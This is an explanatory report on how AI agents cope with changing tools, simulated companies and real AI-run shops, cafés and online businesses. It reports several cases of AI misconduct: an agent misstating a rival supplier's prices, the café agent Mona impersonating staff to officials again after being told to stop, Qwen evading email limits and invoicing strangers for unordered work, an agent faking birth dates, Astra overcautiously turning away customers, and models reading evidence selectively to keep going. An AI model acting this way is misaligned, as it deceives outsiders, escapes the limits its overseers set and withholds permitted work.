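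In the episodes they completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 72 more calls when tool names were reassigned than when they weren't, and Sonnet 5 used about 78 more. Part of the increase came from neither model having tried every tool before the first change. But Toh and colleagues found that the models mostly searched through the tools one after another instead of tracing where each one had gone, and that extra reasoning mainly led to more searching.

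Trying every option is a good way to adapt when each attempt is quick and failure does no harm. It works badly under a time limit, and would work worse for a firm that had to test suppliers or prices on real customers.

### Notes that go out of date

Saving what an agent has learned helps it cope with new tools, but old notes can mislead it. Toh and colleagues gave four of the models a permanent record of what each tool did. When tool names were reassigned, the record raised the share of completed episodes by an average of 14 percentage points. It also cut the number of times Qwen 3.6 27B called a tool by an outdated name from 3.67 per task to 2.05. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more outdated calls with the record, even though it completed more episodes. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) had identified the combination of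 a changed tool and a memory of the old one as a gap in earlier tests.

Qiao and colleagues studied the problem over a longer series of changes. They built software services in 42 areas of work and took them through six versions, in which tools split, merged, disappeared or gained overlapping alternatives. Each task stayed possible in every version. The best agent completed 42.3 percent of the tasks, but this is a poor measure of adaptability because the agents in that comparison had no experience of earlier versions to unlearn. The score mostly reflects how hard it is to find the right tool in a large and badly documented collection. An agent did better when it was given only the relevant, current tools, and telling it the ideal order to use them in made almost no further difference.

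The effect of change is clearer in their tests of "skills", which are written procedures that agents build up from experience. Four automatic methods for writing skills all helped in the first version. By the third and fifth versions, agents using one of these methods completed fewer tasks than agents with no skills.

The researchers then compared three ways of maintaining a collection of skills. The table shows the average share of tasks completed.

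| What happened to the skills after each change | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rebuilt completely | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Edited where needed | 36.8% | 40.8% |

Editing worked best, and it used 30 to 40 percent fewer tokens than rebuilding. The differences are small, and editing is part of a system the researchers designed. Still, the result weakens the idea that an agent can adapt by rewriting all its procedures overnight. For GPT-5.5, rebuilding was no better than doing nothing, presumably because it discarded procedures that still worked along with those that didn't. Editing marked procedures inactive when their tools disappeared, so the agent could use them again if the tools returned.

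### Instructions that are wrong

A change can also make an agent's instructions false. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on tests in which Claude models had instructions describing their surroundings as a simulation, when a setup error meant they were real. The models came across considerable evidence of this but tended to ignore or misinterpret it.

Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing the task. This is somewhat different from taking instructions too literally, though it looks similar. In one case, Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to recognize the signs of a real system, and since their weights were identical, the accumulated context must have made the difference. The person who arrived two hours into the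 Three Mile Island accident had a similar advantage over the operators on duty.

Learning from context can therefore make an agent more rigid as well as more adaptable. Each step an agent takes on a false assumption adds text that fits the assumption, and this text can outweigh new evidence against it. Clearing the context erases what the agent has learned but may also free it from a mistake. Anthropic also found that its newer models reason in this biased way less often, so training can at least reduce the problem.

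### Replacing the model

One of the main advantages that Patel and BCG describe is that an organization can replace an agent overnight. Doing so also disrupts the organization, because the harness, the notes and the staff's expectations all suit the old model, and even a better model can behave differently in ways that matter.

*ScrambleToolBench* shows how differently two models can fail. Every time GPT-5.4 failed an episode, it had given up early, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash failed only by trying until it ran out of steps. A firm using Gemini 3.5 Flash might sensibly limit the number of attempts. If it then switched to GPT-5.4, the limit would do nothing, and the firm would need a way to notice work that the agent had quietly abandoned. Models also differed in how often they immediately repeated a call that had failed at random. Sonnet 5 did so about 72 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.5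 Flash about 13 percent.

This evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared separate models rather than swapping one for another in a working organization. A firm can also prepare for a swap in ways it can't prepare for a change in its market. It can run the new model on last month's work, compare the results with the old model's, and switch one department at a time. Replacing every experienced employee in a human firm on the same day would be far more disruptive. The danger is greatest when a developer withdraws the old model at short notice, or when the firm skips testing because the new model has a higher benchmark score.

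### Changes without an error message

Agents seem to adapt best when a change produces an obvious failure. Calling a renamed tool by its old name returns an error, so the agent can look for the new one. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested harmless changes of this kind, such as renamed fields and outdated examples. Automatic checks could detect 20 of the 22 failures these changes caused in one set of tests, and all 45 in another. Software around the model then repaired many of the failures without retraining. Earlier automation could also detect a broken tool or a missing part, but it usually had to stop until somebody fixed the problem.

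Agents do worse when the old behavior still appears to work. The agents in *FutureSim* got no error for leaving a forecast unchanged. In the services that Qiao and colleagues built, an agent could keep using a familiar procedure without discovering that a newer tool did the same job in fewer steps. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests could keep making progress on their task while wrong about where they were.

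Once these agents recognize a problem, they are much less rigid than a robot cell or a fixed trading rule, and their ability to learn from feedback is improving quickly. They are still rigid in that they can carry out an assignment capably without questioning it. This is a serious weakness for running a business, because customers who leave rarely explain why, so the agent has to notice the problem itself. A simulated company, such as the one in CEO-Bench, tests this better than any set of renamed tools.

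## How do AI agents cope with changing markets in simulated companies?

In CEO-Bench, an AI agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for development and negotiates with large customers. Its score is its cash on the last day. Researchers at Princeton University released this simulation in June 2026.

### Customers the agent can't see into

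The company's potential customers belong to 26 groups, some of which stay hidden until the agent pays for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum quality, which rises with the price charged. The agent never sees these preferences, but it can search 19 database tables of orders, cancellations, support tickets and other records, read complaints on a simulated social network, and write Python code to analyze what it finds.

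On each billing date, a customer compares the plans on offer. For each plan, the surplus is

surplus = *Q* − *R*(*C*),

where *Q* is the quality the customer experiences and *R*(*C*) is the quality they require at price *C*. The customer takes the plan with the largest surplus, and cancels if every plan is too expensive or has a negative surplus.

Suppose a customer will pay $12 a month for a product with a quality of at least 40, and $25 if the quality is at least 60. The company's product has a quality of 50, so she takes the $12 plan. Then a competitor launches a better product, which raises her requirements by 15. She now requires 55 at $12 and cancels on her next billing date, although the company has changed nothing. Customers have different billing dates, so the cancellations are spread over a month. An agent that watches only revenue will notice the problem late, but one that reads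 complaints and support tickets may get some warning.

### Three sources of change

During the simulation, customer groups become more demanding about quality or more sensitive to price at different rates, so a plan that suits two groups in the first month may suit only one of them a year later.

The economy also moves in cycles. A hidden index *I* follows

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ + *η*(*μ*ₜ − *I*ₜ) + noise,

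where *μ* rises and falls in a regular wave and *η* is how quickly the index catches up with it. If the index is at 50, the wave is at 54 and *η* is 0.1, the index moves to 50.4, plus or minus some noise. The index affects how many new customers appear, how much they will pay and how quickly large customers sign contracts. The agent sees only averages of the index, published after a delay, so it may still be reading about growth when a downturn has begun.

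The third source is a competitor that raises customers' expectations from time to time. Some increases follow a preset schedule, while others depend on the agent, because the competitor copies 20 to 50 percent of the company's improvements. Improvements for one customer group are harder to copy than general ones, which rewards an agent that chooses its customers carefully.

These changes are real, but they follow the same rules for all 500 days. The simulation also represents the product by its quality alone, so no customer ever wants a different kind of product. Nothing in CEO-Bench corresponds to the pump plant customer's request for cast iron. CEO-Bench is therefore a better test of whether an agent can keep up with a moving market than of whether it can handle a change nobody planned for.

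### Most of the companies lost money

The researchers ran each of 16 models three times and reported its best run. Only three of the 16 best runs ended with more than the original $1 million.

| | Cash after best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based policy | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
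| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

Four other models went bankrupt every time. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with almost nothing.

Some press reports have much higher figures. *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reported a best result of $47.1 million for Fable 5 from two runs, neither of which went bankrupt. The researchers have since replaced the earlier figures in a published revision with three runs per model.

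Even the revised figures overstate the agents' performance, because they use the best of three runs and an owner gets only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. If we count those as zero, its average was about $3.8 million. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulation's chance events, so the results cover only one economic history, and the models might rank differently in another.

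### Why a simple rule beat every agent

The rule-based policy uses no language model. It charges fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans. It serves one customer group, on which it spends $6,000 a day for development and, from day 20, $750 a day for advertising. It adjusts only its computing capacity and support budget, based on the number of customers. This policy ended with more cash than any agent, which looks like strong evidence that fixed rules cope with change better than agents do.

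But the rule had advantages that the agents lacked. The researchers tried 24 versions of it over the full 500 days, with the same random seed that the agents faced, and reported the best one. The agents had to search for a good policy during the run itself, where every mistake hurt their results. The rule also bought its advertising from the channel that was most effective according to the simulator's settings, which the agents had to work out from sales records.

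The rule's win therefore doesn't show that fixed rules adapt. To test whether they do, the researchers could freeze the winning rule and run it with other random seeds, or in a market that changes in ways the search didn't cover.

One set of prices worked for 500 days, so the simulated market did not change enough to defeat a good fixed plan. Heavy spending on development probably kept quality ahead of customers' rising expectations, although the rule did not measure those expectations. A company can do well in such a market by having a robust plan, without detecting any change. When an agent does badly there, the reason may be that it never found a good plan, which is a different failure from keeping a plan too long.

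Both the agents and the rule could have performed much better. The researchers estimate that a company could make at most about $2.2 billion in cash. This is only a rough ceiling, because they assumed a company could win and keep all 26 customer groups, then cut the result by about half to allow for practical difficulties.

### What the agents did as conditions changed

The notes that three Claude models kept for themselves are better evidence about adaptability than their final cash. Fable 5 kept trying different ways to run the company and was still revising its plan in the last weeks. On day 469 it wrote a program to project its cash at several subscription renewal rates, from 40 to 90 percent of the customers due to pay. It had also accepted early losses, and its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as it spent on product development and finding customers.

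Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became passive once it had built up some cash. On day 231 it accurately calculated that all 10,613 customers it had classed as marginal on one plan had cancelled that week when their payments came due. It used these figures to forecast the next week's cash in some detail, but then mostly protected the money it had left. The company lost all its customers around the middle of the simulation and never won them back.

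Opus 4.7 cut back much earlier, repeatedly choosing to save cash and wait. Its best run ended with 7 percent of its starting money. Saving makes sense during a short disturbance, but expectations in this market kept rising, so a company that stopped improving its product fell further behind.

A company can also finish with a lot of cash after its business has failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's company grew faster than the others, then gradually lost its customers and had none by day 420. Of the three companies that made money, only Fable 5's still had customers at the end, so an owner who wanted to stay in business after day 500 would have much preferred it. Winding a company down can still be the right choice when the score counts only cash on day 500.

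The researchers also measured a few habits associated with success. Fable 5 put 88 percent of its development spending into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.8 and 11 percent for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs. The two Claude models also forecast their own cash more accurately in the first four weeks than three weaker models. These habits may have helped, but a comparison of five models can't separate their effect from that of other differences in capability.

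### Removing the competitor

One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of change. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers weakened the competitor, then limited it to its preset schedule, and finally removed it. Weaker competitors generally made the task easier, and removing the competitor helped a lot.

The researchers conclude that the changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty. That is plausible, but removing a competitor that keeps raising expectations makes the market both more stable and less demanding. A cleaner comparison would include a competitor that raises expectations on the first day, by as much as the normal one does on average, and then does nothing more. If agents still did much better against that competitor than against the normal one, change itself would be the problem.

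A shorter version of the simulation suggests that market changes are not the agents' only problem. The agents had to maximize their cash over 50 days, which gave the market less time to change, but no model tested ended with more cash than it started with. This is partly because investments in this market take weeks to pay off, but an agent that knew it had only 50 days could have invested less.

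The harness, the software around the model, also affected performance. In the main runs, a simple harness erased the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a memory file the agent could edit. The researchers also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two popular harnesses for programming. Both agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and made less money than with the simple harness. The researchers suspect that the instructions built into these programming harnesses suit software engineering rather than running a company.

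### Eight companies in one market

The competitor in CEO-Bench is a formula, whereas *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight agents in one market. Each agent uses a different model and runs its own company. The companies start identical, with $500,000 in cash and some inventory. For 500 days they sell products in three quality tiers to three kinds of customers, and the agents can revise their prices, inventory, marketing and capacity every seven days.

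Each customer chooses among all the products on sale or buys nothing. If product *i* has an attractiveness of *aᵢ* and buying nothing has an attractiveness of *a*₀, the chance that a customer picks product *i* is

*aᵢ*/(*a*₀ + the sum of *a* over all the products).

Suppose two companies' products each have an attractiveness of 2, and the option of buying nothing has an attractiveness of 4. Each product then gets 2/8, or 25 percent, of the customers. If one company cuts its price and its product's attractiveness rises to 4, the other company's share falls to 2/10, or 20 percent, so it loses a fifth of its sales without having changed anything. As in automated trading, each agent's decisions are part of the conditions that the others have to adapt to.

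In the main evaluation, Yan and colleagues ran nine line-ups with three random seeds each, for a total of 27 runs. One line-up had all eight agents, and in each of the other eight, a rule-based policy replaced one agent. The score is the company's final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value.

| | Average score | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0% |
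| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0% |
| Rule-based policy | −$47,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 13% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 38% |

Most of the average scores are negative, but that alone doesn't show that the agents adapted badly. Eight companies shared a limited number of customers, so some might have lost money whatever they did.

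In extra runs with one of the seeds, Yan and colleagues replaced each agent in turn with a company that kept its starting settings for all 500 days. Six of the eight agents did better than that company, but Sonnet 5 did about $132,000 worse and Doubao Seed 1.8 about $338,000 worse. Both had responded to their rivals, so responding didn't guarantee a better result than changing nothing. Doubao followed DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes discounted further, and Sonnet 5 increased its development spending when it faced GPT-5.6 Sol.

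The profitable agents seem to have matched their spending to demand. Astra repeatedly cut stock and capacity it wasn't using. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and then reduced its capacity as demand weakened. Qwen wrote itself rules for when to reverse a price or budget change, which is an easy way to avoid sticking with a failed experiment. Yan and colleagues offer these patterns only as possible explanations for the profits, because they did not test what happens when an agent stops behaving this way.

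GPT-5.6 Sol lost to the rule in CEO-Bench but beat the one here, earning $132,000 more than the rule did in the same position. Yan and colleagues also chose their rule by searching, but they searched separately from the evaluation, in markets with nine companies instead of eight. This fits the idea that CEO-Bench's rule won because it was tuned to one history. The two simulations differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

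The scores varied considerably between runs, although the lower ranks were fairly stable. When Yan and colleagues repeated all nine line-ups twice with the same seed, Sol's average score went from $87,000 to $17,000 and then $67,000, and Qwen's changed sign twice. They did not test other patterns of demand, so we don't know whether Astra would still lead if demand had larger swings.

### Two businesses with less to adapt to

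*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models a simulated startup with $200,000, eight employees and one year to make money by completing contracts. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the original description, so the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent sees only its 20 most recent turns and has to write down anything it will need later. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of $1.27 million, while seven of the 12 models finished with less than $200,000.

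This tests learning well but adaptability poorly, because the same clients are dishonest throughout and the simulation has no random outside shocks. An agent that has worked out which clients to avoid never needs to change its mind.

Some agents did not act on what they had learned. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of money left, then accepted a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one job at a time and accepted four on the next turn. These cases show a gap between reasoning and action, according to He and colleagues. But the researchers had also told every agent to run several jobs at once when possible, so Sonnet may have put that instruction ahead of its own experience. A company that wants its agents to adapt would have to tell them whether instructions or experience should take priority.

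In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent has $500 and a year to make money from one simulated vending machine. Sales depend on price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Deliveries can arrive late, suppliers can close or try to cheat the agent, and customers can demand refunds. Losing a supplier is a shock, but the agent can usually find another and continue the same business.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has the latest of these scores, from September. GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol made $14,428. The averages were lower for Claude Opus 5, at $11,182, for Grok 4.7, at $10,537, and for Claude Opus 5.5, at $9,235. Some of this money came from behavior that might drive away a real company's suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old supplier's prices had been about a fifth lower than they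 really were.

Success with the vending machine does not predict success in CEO-Bench very well. Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 with the vending machine, one of the highest scores, but it was the model that fell back on saving cash in CEO-Bench. Fable 5 was the best agent in CEO-Bench but averaged only about $5,700 with the vending machine. The need to adapt may explain part of this, but so may the need to invest. A vending machine can earn back the cost of its stock within days, while the software company has to spend heavily for weeks before it makes a profit.

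The four simulations differ greatly in how much their worlds change.

| | What changes during a run | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Customers' demands, the economy, the competitor's quality | The kind of product, and the rules behind the changes |
| CEO Arena | Rivals' prices and spending, demand | The range of products and types of customers |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Weather, season, deliveries, which suppliers are open | The location and the type of business |
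| YC-Bench | Salaries, skills and clients' trust, mostly through the agent's own choices | Which clients are dishonest |

A competitive version of Vending-Bench adds another kind of change, because three agents run machines at the same location and can start price wars or trade with each other. In four such games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, about 27 percent less than it made alone. Grok 4.7 made 25 percent less and Opus 5.5 made 12 percent less. These drops don't measure adaptability, because the agents also shared customers and faced competition from the start.

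### The missing comparisons

None of these simulations has a measured human baseline, so they can't show whether agents adapt better or worse than people. The closest substitute is an Andon Labs estimate, reported by the research group Epoch AI, that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2, four times Astra's score. But that figure is a calculation, and real people running the machine for a simulated year might make far less. Each company also has a single agent in charge, so the simulations don't show whether a staff of agents would correct one another or repeat the same mistake.

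The results also become outdated quickly. The revised version of CEO-Bench does not include GPT-6 Astra, which led both CEO Arena and Vending-Bench 2, so the CEO-Bench results probably understate what the best agents can now do.

A larger gap is that nobody has let an agent settle into one of these markets and then changed the market without telling it. Simulations are ideal for this because researchers can copy them. They could run a company to day 250, make two copies, change customers' preferences in one, and let the same agent continue in both. Comparing the copies would show how far the agent's performance fell and how long it took to recover.

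They would also need to allow for the possibility that the new market is simply worse. One way is to calculate

share of the possible recovery = (*A* − *F*)/(*B* − *F*),

where *A* is what the agent earns after the change, *F* is what it would earn by continuing its old policy, and *B* is what a policy tuned to the new market would earn. If the old policy would earn $4,000 a week, a tuned one $8,000 and the agent earns $7,000, the agent has achieved 75 percent of the possible recovery. By this measure, an agent that never changed its policy would score zero, however well it had done before.

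One pair of runs would not be enough, since Sol's results in CEO Arena varied by tens of thousands of dollars even with the same seed. Ten pairs would cost only about $2,100, since a year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees, according to Andon Labs. Real businesses, such as those in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, face changes that no programmer chose, but no one can rerun the same year to compare results.

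## What has happened in real businesses run by AI agents?

Since 2025, AI agents have run a shop, a café, several vending machines and about two dozen short-lived online businesses. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by putting them in charge of real operations, set up most of these, so much of the evidence comes from one company. Its staff were usually close by when something went wrong.

### A refrigerator in Anthropic's office

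In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

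The shop lost money, mostly through bad decisions. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost about $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss.

Claudius responded to what customers wanted. It began stocking metal objects after the first request, and it started a pre-order service when an employee suggested one. It was worse at sticking to a correction. When an employee questioned a 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. Anthropic reports that Claudius was offering them again within days.

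Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers and check suppliers' websites. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius, which had been too easily swayed, to research both price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were realistic.

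Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. In a small example of correlated failure, both were ready to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

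The model, the tools and the procedures all changed between the phases, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the job easier.

Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* were much tougher customers when Anthropic let them test the setups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and Il Sole 24 Ore adds that this included a PlayStation 5. The move to a newsroom was an unusually harsh distribution shift, because the agent now faced customers who were trying to break the system.

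By August 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

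### Luna's store

Andon Labs' next project was a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the company gave $100,000 and a corporate card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It keeps track of the shop through security cameras, e-mail and a telephone line. The human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

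After about four months, Luna's store had roughly $62,000 left. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports revenue of about $25,000 from 800 products, and a cost of about $26,000 for running the AI, or around $6,500 a month for management alone. The store was not even cheap to run, as the automated factories that adapted badly were while conditions stayed the same.

Some of Luna's decisions were odd. It charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25. It also told the staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to phone it to ask for prices. The staff labeled the goods anyway, though Luna still set the prices.

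In the best-known incident, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

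Luna did anticipate one change. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the shop opened, it wrote that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI and that this would not sustain a three-year lease. It made consignment deals with local artists and started a book club. By September, the shop was also selling tea and ceramics from local traders and holding craft evenings. An employee finds many of the partners, and Luna negotiates the terms. These responses were sensible but not enough. According to Slashdot, a reporter who visited in September found no customers.

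### Mona's café

The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the staff, orders the supplies and handles the paperwork, while human baristas make the coffee. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes the café as looking like any other coffee shop.

Mona's early purchases suggested that it had little grasp of how a kitchen works. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it proposed using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. Mona had detected a real problem and acted on it quickly, which the pump plant's scheduler could not do, but its solution was useless.

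Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, because it thought officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did this again under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

These mistakes also affected people outside the café. When Mona ordered the wrong thing, it often sent the supplier several e-mails with the subject "EMERGENCY". It applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they sent the application back. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. The café's accounts are also an incomplete measure of the mistakes' effects, because they leave out the time that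 suppliers and officials spent putting things right.

The café's sales also appear to have fallen sharply. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening, or roughly $270 a day if that covers about three weeks. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. To match the spring's daily sales with so few purchases, customers would have to spend at least $27 each, which is a lot for coffee and a sandwich.

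Of these businesses, the café comes closest to a real test of adaptability, because it lost many of its customers and had not won them back about six months later. It probably lost them because the publicity wore off. But a human manager might not have done any better with a café whose main attraction had been that an AI ran it.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' largest trial, Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), began on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 each and ran them for 77 hours. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting, e-mail and a browser, and could create more agents to help them (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). They could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something that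 customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money. The losses in the table come from the figures Andon Labs published for each business, and the revenue figures come from Faisal.

| | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130, $311 |

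Astra came first by doing the least. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses, and Astra apparently worked this out. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly saved cash and waited in CEO-Bench. This approach can win a three-day contest, but a company can't survive on it.

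Fable was closer to running a real business. If each loss is spending minus revenue, its five businesses spent about $1,711 to bring in $698. One business, which sold same-day funeral programs, accounted for half of the losses and nearly half of the revenue. Fable turned 1.7 percent of its ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to break even. That estimate leaves out the cost of filling the extra orders and the cost of running the AI, which Andon Labs did not count.

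The trial was too short for an agent to learn much from its customers. Eleven sales at a conversion rate of 1.7 percent means about 650 clicks, or 130 for each business. At that rate, a business with 130 clicks has an 11 percent chance of selling nothing. One of Fable's businesses sold nothing, which could easily have been bad luck. An agent that rewrote its website after a day without sales would often have been reacting to noise.

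Faisal's press article also says that Astra took the requirement to deliver within 24 hours so literally that it refused people who were ready to pay, including an actor who plays Santa and was free in time. Andon Labs' figures for the 15 businesses add up exactly to Faisal's totals, which is some reason to trust the article, but this anecdote is secondhand and hard to follow. An actor sounds more like a supplier than a customer, and if the actor was available within 24 hours, a literal reading would have allowed the booking. Astra seems to have been too cautious or to have misapplied the rule.

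The article also reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses and made 21 requests for human help, although the businesses were supposed to run without any. Neon did more of these tasks itself, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. An agent that never asks for help may just be more willing to make things up, rather than more capable.

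### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs, another company that studies agents, got worse results in a similar trial with fewer rules. It gave each of seven models $300 and an unlocked computer for 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their money and used about $2,800 of computing. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

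The most active agents sent spam. Qwen 3.8 wrote to the owners of software projects, offering to audit their code. When it reached the limit on its e-mail account, it bought another e-mail service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it. Qwen then noticed that Stripe, a payment company, e-mails invoices to customers. It called this "a delivery mechanism I fully control" and sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and voided the invoices. Grok 4.5, which had been sending unwanted offers to job seekers, found the same way around its e-mail limit.

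Qwen adapted very quickly in one sense, because it restored its ability to reach people within the trial after its conditions changed. But the limits exist because people dislike unwanted e-mail, and Qwen treated them as a technical obstacle, changing its method without reconsidering whether its plan was good.

In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing business, an iPhone app with 61 users. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports a $447 loss and says the agent made several legitimate improvements to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Reaching customers was still the hardest part of the job, even with a finished product.

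### Which failures were rigidity?

Most of these businesses were not making money before anything changed, so their results provide little evidence about adaptability. The same is true of the early troubles at General Motors' Hamtramck plant, which never worked as planned.

Weak business judgment explains the largest share of the failures. Turning down $100 for a $15 product and selling $50,000 of credit for $1,000 would be mistakes even in a stable market. These agents changed their prices readily, often because a customer had asked them to, but they did so for bad reasons.

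An agent that loses its memory has almost the opposite problem from a rigid one. An old-fashioned attendance program would have applied Luna's policy on the first day the employee broke it. Another Andon Labs agent lost track of its work when about 25 journalists at *Fortune* gave it dozens of orders at once. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An agent can't adapt well without an accurate picture of what it is already doing.

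Following rules literally would be the agents' clearest similarity to the pump plant's scheduler, but there is little evidence that they did so. The delivery story is doubtful. Mona may have impersonated a second colleague because it took the ban to cover only the first colleague's name, but it could equally have forgotten or ignored the ban.

Waiting for a prompt makes a business rigid. Luna had the policy, the records of lateness and the authority to recommend dismissal, but did not act until somebody asked. The sleeping agents had most of their money left and days to try something else. Both could have acted but had no reliable trigger, much like the forecasting agents that kept advancing the calendar without revising their forecasts.

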